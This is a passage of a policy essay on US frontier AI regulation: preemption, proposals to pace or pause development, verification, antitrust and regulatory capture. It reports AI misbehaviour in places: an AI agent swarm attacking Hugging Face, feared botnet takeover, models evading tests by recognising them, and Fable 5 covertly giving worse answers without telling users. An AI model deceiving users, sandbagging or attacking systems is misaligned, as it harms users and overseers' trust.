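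On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version with what she calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more than it does. She has not released the full text. Someone will have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, a state requires faster incident reports than Congress does but sets lower fines.

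A federal floor would meet most of Bullock's objection, because states could still respond to new dangers. But the tech right would lose most of what it wanted from preemption. Companies would face federal audits without getting a single rulebook, because they would have to obey the federal law and then check whether California, New York or Illinois required more.

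## Would a pause or coordinated slowdown work?

The FRONTIER Act would let officials suspend a dangerous model, but it wouldn't limit how fast a company builds the next one. Several other proposals would slow development itself. People tend to call them all a pause, though they differ quite a bit. Critics raise four objections: China wouldn't stop, nobody could check that companies had slowed down, delay would lead to more deaths and less growth, and an agreement among the leading companies would be a cartel.

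### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

Tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked laboratories to "immediately pause" their most advanced training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the letter changed nothing because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow.

In October 2025 the same institute published a more drastic statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Companies could keep improving ordinary AI products under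 such a ban, but the statement gives no test for when a system is too close to superintelligence.

Employees of the leading AI companies published a much milder statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked Washington to back work with other countries on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time" (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

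The July statement calls for the means to slow down later, but not for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026) that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But some signatories want more than the text requests. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

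Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

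His plan has three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.

2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes this difficult.

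3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman replied in a post, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). The heads of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also agreed within a day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*), though Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia had already dissented. In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. The same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so critics who accuse Amodei of wanting to halt AI are wrong about his position.

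### "Agree not to build it"

Sacks answered that Anthropic and OpenAI are themselves the frontier developers. If they feared superintelligence, he wrote, the simplest solution was "for you to agree not to build it". Constantin reports that Sacks also told them to stop seeking an antitrust waiver, since he would rather rely on product liability.

A simple game shows why two companies might fail to take that advice. Companies A and B each choose to slow down or race. The numbers are how much each company values the result, with A's first.

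| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B slows, company A gets a payoff of 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, even though each would get 3 if both slowed. Promising to slow down doesn't help, because each company still does better by breaking the promise.

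A penalty can change this. If a company loses more than 1 point for breaking the agreement, slowing becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. If an inspector catches only half of the violations, the penalty has to be more than 2 points. The penalty has to rise as cheating gets harder to detect, and no penalty is enough if nobody can detect it.

One good defence of Sacks's position is that companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose two companies promise to slow down, and if either cheats, the other sees it and both race in every later round. A company that cheats gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in each later round, so it has no reason to cheat if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. A few large companies that watch one another closely might manage this without a regulator. It would be harder if AI could soon automate its own development,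 because a company might expect one successful round of cheating to give it a lasting lead.

The other defence is that the numbers may be wrong. An executive who believed that racing ahead could cause a catastrophe might value racing alone at 2.5 instead of 4. The executive's company would then slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and an honest agreement could be enough. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei is very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Sacks can fairly ask why companies that describe such dangers keep developing AI.

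Companies can also pause on their own. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reports. But a company has more reason to stop after its own system breaks out and hacks someone than after a rival's system does.

A third company makes an agreement between two harder to keep. If A and B slow down while C races, A and B might get 1 each, which is worse than if they had never agreed. Meta could be the third company. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not want to join an "AI OPEC", according to *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026). OPEC is the group of oil-exporting countries that limits production to support prices. Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement, but an employee's signature doesn't commit the company.

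### How much time could the United States buy without China?

How much a third entrant matters depends on how far behind it is. Suppose American companies lead by three months and cut their speed in half, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies catch up after six months, when the Americans have made three months of progress, so the slowdown has delayed American progress by three months. In general, the leaders can delay their progress by about the length of their lead before others catch up.

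Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead may be longer. Sacks's June estimate of six to nine months is in the same range.

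Amodei hopes for more time than that. He writes that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, American companies would lose their lead if they slowed down by that much, unless something slowed China too. This is partly why he wants to keep export controls on chips. Slower American progress might also delay Chinese laboratories to the extent that they learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much.

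Some people in the safety movement make the same calculation. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland concludes that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to.

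The tech right's China objection is therefore strong against a long slowdown by American companies alone. It is weaker against the July statement, which asks for an international effort, and against Amodei's third step. Those proposals depend on what China would accept, and no one has yet tested that by making a serious offer.

Beijing's recent statements give some reason to try for a coordinated slowdown. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. That month, an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential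 risk in such an authoritative outlet. But a government that worries about AI could still refuse to slow down, especially if it suspects that an agreement would keep it in second place.

Talks between the two governments have produced a much more modest plan, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took to set it up in September, during a Chinese state visit. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

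The US government hasn't offered to slow down either. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The claim that China would refuse to stop is plausible, but both governments currently want their companies to continue.

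### What could inspectors check?

The July signatories accept much of the objection about verification. They concede that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace frontier AI development, and they ask for help building them. Some partial methods already exist.

Embedded evaluators are the furthest along. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. By mid-November OpenAI had made agreements with METR and three other organisations. These evaluators can see training methods and internal incidents that an outsider testing a finished model would miss.

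Amodei compares the outside evaluators that AI companies invite in to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties, while invited evaluators have no such penalties behind them. Sacks also disputes that METR, one of the evaluators, is independent of Anthropic. The arrangement covers only companies that agree to it.

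Inspectors can also estimate computing use from cloud companies' records and satellite pictures of large data centres and their cooling equipment. But a training run of about 10^26 operations could be done with 10,000 chips in four months. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the run would draw roughly 14 megawatts, or 1.4% of the power of a one-gigawatt site. A satellite couldn't distinguish it from the work of answering customers' questions. A limit on very large runs would also miss a lot of training, since Kaplan disclosed in December that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

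To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors would need access to the hardware or to reliable records. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes one method, in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training and the developer keeps a record of the training run. Inspectors could then check whether the snapshots match the record. The method would depend on knowing where most of the advanced chips are, and no two governments use such a system to check each other's AI development.

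Algorithmic research is even harder to inspect. A company could obey a limit on large training runs while using thousands of AI agents to look for better training methods in small experiments. Inspectors inside the company might notice, but they would need to know how much the research was allowed to speed up. There is no agreed unit for measuring that, which is a serious gap in Amodei's idea of a speed limit.

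An agreement also needs rules for when to stop and restart. Felstead quotes Anthropic's own requirement that a credible pause specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." He describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that fills in part of this:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers receive a warning.

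3. The others pause work on similar models.

4. Researchers investigate the danger and look for ways to reduce it.

5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that everyone set in advance.

This scheme is easier to check than a general promise to go slower, because a failed test gives everyone a definite event to respond to. But developers would have to agree on what counts as a similar model, and a model that recognised the test could behave well and pass.

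Nolan reports that some experts would like an agreement similar to nuclear arms control. Such an agreement would require each government to give foreign inspectors access to data centres that may also do military work. Verification is probably feasible among a handful of cooperating American companies, but verification between the United States and China would take institutions and equipment that don't exist yet.

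### What would a delay cost?

Andreessen put the humanitarian objection most strongly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Amodei accepts the reasoning. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that medicine could cure a few years later.

A pause could lead to millions of deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about 6 million more deaths. That is a good reason not to slow down just to feel safer.

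But the same calculation can support a delay. There are about 8 billion people, so a one-year delay that led to 6 million deaths would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points. For a disaster that would kill 100 million people, the delay would have to cut the chance by 6 percentage points. Someone who shares Andreessen's view that fears of catastrophe are a panic will think even the first figure is too high an estimate of how much a delay would reduce the risk, while most people in the safety movement would consider it very low.

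Both figures assume that the benefits stop completely for a year. Amodei's proposal would let companies keep training models, and doctors and scientists could keep using existing ones. Slow clinical trials would also delay many new drugs, however capable the models became. But a delay saves nobody if companies waste the time. Amodei argues that researchers now have something useful to study, because current models are a "gold mine of insight" into how AI systems go wrong.

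The economic cost could arrive sooner. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI and that a record one-third of American wealth was in those shares. A slowdown that disappointed investors could hurt people who have never used a chatbot. Share prices can fall without a loss of output, though, and a serious AI disaster would probably reduce both.

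### When coordination becomes a cartel

Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Some people outside the tech right agree with him. In the *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) reports a similar complaint from former OpenAI employee Zack Kass.

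Economists also use the two-company game to describe cartels, which helps explain the suspicion. Two oil producers would both earn more if they limited production, but each is tempted to sell extra. Antitrust law is meant to keep them competing, because their customers gain from it. If AI companies agreed to slow down, they could save billions on training while their customers waited longer for better models. The agreement would benefit the public only if the reduction in danger outweighed the harm of that delay.

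Anthropic answers that a slowdown would help its rivals. In a statement in The Code, the company says its preferred version would restrain the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". That would be unusual for a cartel, since cartels usually try to keep competitors from taking their customers. But the leaders would still save money in the meantime, so the point weakens the cartel charge without refuting it.

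Antitrust law is fairly clear about the most ambitious agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, under the "rule of reason". But they treat some agreements, including ones between competitors to limit output, as "illegal per se" and condemn them without considering the justification.

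Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on how a pause is designed. If each company decides on its own to stop under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract that lets the same auditor trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement among the companies, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product. If the companies formally promise one another to stop, a court could treat the promise as illegal per se. The features that make a pause work, such as commitments, inspections and penalties, also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

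Arguing that the agreement protects the public might not help. When an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety, the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks to outsiders, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Cooperation that doesn't restrict output should carry less legal risk. In an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead discusses joint safety testing and information sharing, and worries that fear of antitrust law may deter even those.

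Amodei asked for less than a general exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wrote that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

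On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss a court finds). Stan notes that the complaint quotes the executives' public statements and contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, but doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake.

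The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement and that it harmed customers. That may be difficult, since Anthropic and its rivals kept releasing stronger models through the autumn. Executives who say publicly that the industry should slow down haven't necessarily agreed with one another to do so.

Even so, the lawsuit weakens Sacks's reply. A literal agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI not to build superintelligence is the kind Felstead considers most likely to be illegal, so the companies weren't inventing the antitrust obstacle. Sacks's argument is stronger if he means that each company should decide separately to stop, but then each faces the incentive to race.

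Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies could use guidelines to specify which safety discussions they consider lawful and when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason, without giving AI companies a broad exemption they might abuse. But guidelines don't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so they wouldn't have stopped the September lawsuit.

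A law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring. It could also supply the penalties that a private agreement lacks. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

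## Is safety regulation a bid for regulatory capture by AI companies?

A law that made every developer stop at a set level of capability could give AI companies much of what they would gain by forming a cartel. Andreessen and Sacks suspect that some AI companies ask for regulation for that kind of reason.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and raised costs

The suspicion has a long history in economics. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He explained that an established industry might prefer regulation to a subsidy because cash attracts new firms that take a share of it, while limits on entry let the existing firms keep the gains. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start in the 33 years since Congress set it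 up.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now identify it with the idea. According to a critique in ProMarket, Stigler overclaimed in his most famous line. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. For example, a large company can afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective much more easily than a small one can.

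In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle extended Stigler's theory to include people who want a rule for its own sake. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support the same laws because they sell alcohol illegally and make more money when legal sellers are closed. The Baptists provide the public argument for the laws. Neither group has to lie for this to work, and the two don't have to meet.

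Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed how a company can gain from a rule that costs it money. Suppose a safety standard raises the largest company's costs by $1 per unit and its small rivals' costs by $4 per unit. If the rivals cut their output and the market price rises by $3, the largest company makes $2 more on every unit, even if no rival goes out of business.

A company can't profit from a costly rule if customers can easily switch to a supplier the rule doesn't cover, because prices then can't rise. For American AI companies, that supplier might be a Chinese laboratory that publishes its models' weights. An American developer hoping to profit from regulation would also need the government to keep customers away from those models.

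### From Andreessen's bootleggers to Sacks's Anthropic

In June 2023, Andreessen applied Yandle's pair of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors protected from new startup and open source competition". He thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to make banks safer. The largest banks grew larger after it passed. Peltzman also blames the law's costs for driving out many smaller banks.

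In the version of the essay on a16z, his firm's website, Andreessen goes further and says that some of the Baptists are also bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI. That argument is too broad, because it would also mean that nobody should trust a salaried fire inspector or a venture capitalist who says AI is safe. Andreessen fairly adds that questioning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits.

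A month later Marc Andreessen complained on a podcast that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the AI business without "fleets of lawyers". *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reports that his firm declined to say which companies he meant. OpenAI was the obvious candidate, since Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May. Fortune (2023) noted that Altman said he, too, opposed regulatory capture.

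By October 2025 the main target was Anthropic. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks replied the next day that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch also quotes Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

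Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules now could prevent an overreaction like the one that had hurt nuclear power. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue and had proposed an early version of it. He added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of start-ups as customers, so hurting them would make no sense.

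The customer argument is only partly convincing, because some start-ups are competitors rather than customers. Anthropic could want a start-up that builds a legal assistant on top of Claude to do well and still want one that trains its own frontier model to fail.

Sacks's claim about the states is wrong as he put it, because very few of the state AI laws passed in 2025 concerned frontier safety and many more dealt with deepfakes. Voters dislike fake nude photographs, so legislators had a reason to act on deepfakes without any prompting from Anthropic.

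Sacks repeated the capture charge in August 2026. According to Kahn, Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". Amodei conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power.

### What a $2 million rule costs

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year for lawyers, testing and paperwork. The table shows what share of each company's revenue that would be. The last row uses Anthropic's reported revenue rate in August 2026.

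| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| $5 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| $65 billion | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Andreessen's argument, in its simplest form, is that without an exemption the law could put the smallest company out of business while barely affecting the largest. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but an exemption below $500 million removes the problem for the smallest company.

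The exemption for companies with less revenue doesn't help one with $600 million, which might be Anthropic's most serious new competitor. That company pays about 100 times as large a share of its revenue to comply as Anthropic does. At $499 million in revenue it owed nothing, but a little more growth made it responsible for the full cost of compliance.

Still, a third of one per cent is unlikely to decide whether a company survives. SB 53 also applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. One such training run costs a little over $80 million at the chip rent assumed earlier, and a company that can afford that can usually afford $2 million for compliance.

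Heavier duties would put smaller companies at a greater disadvantage. If government examiners, outside audits and delayed releases cost $60 million a year, the challenger would lose 10% of its revenue and Anthropic would lose 0.09%. The capture objection is therefore much stronger against a licensing agency than against a law that makes companies publish documents. Legislators could reduce the sudden jump in compliance costs by phasing duties in as a company grows, which the FRONTIER Act partly does with its three tiers.

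Stigler's theory also helps explain why these exemptions exist. He thought small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest ones only 3.8%. State legislators have similarly favored AI start-ups, so these laws are poorly suited to shutting out small competitors, whatever Anthropic intended.

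### What the companies lobbied for

If safety regulation is a capture scheme, the leading companies should support it, it should burden new entrants more than it burdens those companies, and their support should begin when regulation becomes profitable for them. The positions they took on three important proposals mostly contradict the first prediction.

| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 |
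|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Supported | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public support before it passed | Had asked for relief from state laws |
| Google | Opposed | No public support | Lobbied for it |
| Meta | Opposed | No public support | Lobbied for it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Critical | Supported |

SB 1047 would have placed heavier duties on AI developers than any other bill that reached a governor's desk, and most of the companies it would have covered tried to stop it. OpenAI wrote to Senator Wiener in August 2024 that Congress, not California, should make such rules. Anthropic first asked legislators to drop the planned regulator and to limit penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would be unlikely to ask for changes that made the bill less expensive to comply with.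 After legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a newcomer trying to catch up, also said California should probably pass the bill. The regulatory capture theory predicts that a challenger would oppose it, though Musk had warned about AI for years and had a quarrel with OpenAI.

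The Decoder reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support California's SB 53, and that OpenAI said after the law passed that it could "live with it". Andreessen Horowitz opposed New York's RAISE Act, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried in June 2025 that its fines could hurt smaller developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the final version in December, after Governor Hochul had brought it close to SB 53.

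The federal proposals of 2026 fit the capture theory better. Anthropic published its own framework and circulated a bill. OpenAI called for compulsory government testing that couldn't block a release, and endorsed the Illinois audit law. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body to oversee frontier developers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a slowdown, comparing it to OPEC. In two years, three of the four leading companies had moved towards some kind of formal oversight.

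That change has two good explanations, and its timing is consistent with both. The models became more dangerous, as Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face showed. The companies also became rich enough to absorb almost any compliance cost. Anthropic's annual revenue rate was $1 billion in early 2025, according to Amodei, and had reached $65 billion by August 2026.

Anthropic's critics often cite its timetable in June 2026. According to The Next Web, it filed confidentially on 1 June to sell shares to the public, published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown on 5 June, and released Fable 5 on 9 June. The release briefly gave Anthropic the clear lead among public models. A leader has the most to gain from a slowdown, so the sequence deserves some suspicion. But telling investors that the whole industry may need to slow down could also put them off buying shares. Gavin Baker, the investor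 whose comments started the August argument, complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder. If he's right, the warnings cost Anthropic money too.

A company can also capture regulation by making it weak. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that legislators who don't understand AI turn to the leading companies for help, so those companies often write the rules they will have to follow. Anthropic's leaked bill, which includes self-certified evaluators, supports this argument. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) similarly dismissed Amodei's September proposals as "relatively toothless".

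Sacks and Legum can't both be right about the same proposal, because a rule too weak to constrain companies doesn't keep start-ups out of the market. A weak rule may still protect large companies from a stronger one later. Stigler's word "designed" covers both kinds of rule, but the proposal Anthropic's lobbyists sent to Congress is better described as the weak kind.

### The hidden limits on Fable 5

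The best evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by Anthropic doesn't involve regulation. When the company released Fable 5, critics found a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its safety tests and limits. According to the paragraph, if Fable detected a request for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, it would give a worse answer without telling the user.

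Fable openly sent risky questions about biology or hacking to a weaker model, but in this case it gave users no warning. An engineer at a rival laboratory could have spent a week following bad advice without knowing that the model's capabilities had been limited. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The few users affected would have included some of the people most able to compete with Anthropic.

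Ball, then still at FAI, called the policy "secret sabotage", according to Goldman. He thought it greatly strengthened the case that labs talk up the dangers as an excuse for acting like monopolists. His claim was narrower than Sacks's, because he wasn't saying Anthropic had invented the dangers. Less than a month later he joined OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, but plenty of people with no such connection agreed with him, including safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic.

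Anthropic had a safety reason for the limits. It fears that AI systems could soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's control, and it didn't want to help careless developers reach that point. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening the model for everyone else who tried. If the research is too dangerous to assist, Anthropic's own work needs limits too. When a restriction binds only competitors, outsiders can't tell from the restriction itself whether the motive is safety or profit.

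Anthropic apologised within a day or so of the release and said it would make the limits visible, but it didn't remove them. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought the company should have dropped this category of refusals entirely. Visible refusals are much less objectionable, because a competitor can at least take its questions to another model.

Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more consolidated. Anthropic's hidden limits would have had both effects to a small degree. A transparency law would have helped somewhat, since outsiders learned about the limits only because the company had described them in a safety document.

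### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

In October 2026, after the call to pace the frontier had revived the accusation of regulatory capture, the blogger Scott Alexander responded with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Alexander (2026) argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid.

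To show what outside experts think, he cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer such a survey, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The result still makes it very hard to believe that Anthropic's marketing department invented the fear. But it is much weaker evidence about regulation, because a researcher can see a 10% chance of disaster and think, as Ball might, that licences would make it worse.

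Alexander also lists people who gave up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for the work behind modern AI. Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and Bengio has given similar warnings. LeCun isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

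Amodei's history is the most direct answer to Sacks. He took part in a long recorded discussion of the risks from superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told 80,000 Hours that he hoped AI organisations would cooperate on safety as more of them joined the field. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money.

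So the charge that Anthropic's leaders are faking their fear is almost certainly false. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), by Semafor's technology editor, reaches the same view. But Yandle's theory applies even when the Baptists are sincere. Amodei was a Baptist in Yandle's sense long before he had anything to sell. Now that he has a great deal to sell, his sincere beliefs about which rules are wise could easily drift towards rules that suit Anthropic, and he might not notice.

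In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related point against Alexander. He compares an entrepreneur's domineering plan for winning the AI race with a thoughtful plan that Alexander had defended, in which responsible companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin writes that the two plans differ completely in tone but amount to the same thing in practice. Similarly, a licence that keeps a competitor out of the market has the same effect even if the person who asked for it meant well.

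Capture could also make AI less safe. If officials rely on the leading company for advice, they may approve its risky model and hold up a safer one from a competitor. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI regulation is unsafe*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, complained that advocates of regulation had hardly thought about such dangers. Safety advocates' anger over the leaked Anthropic bill suggests they think about them more now.

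### Companies that want light rules

Companies can profit from lobbying against rules as well as for them. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Google and Meta would have saved money and avoided lawsuits. By the tests Sacks applies to Anthropic, Google's and Meta's lobbying looks at least as self-interested as Anthropic's, because they consistently opposed the rules that would have cost them the most.

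Andreessen has financial interests at stake too. When he attacked the "big companies" in 2023, he sat on the board of Meta, which was then giving away some of the leading open-weight models. Protecting open-source AI from regulation helped Meta as well as students and start-ups. His firm has also invested in OpenAI and in many smaller companies. His arguments could still be right despite these interests, as could Amodei's despite Anthropic's revenue.

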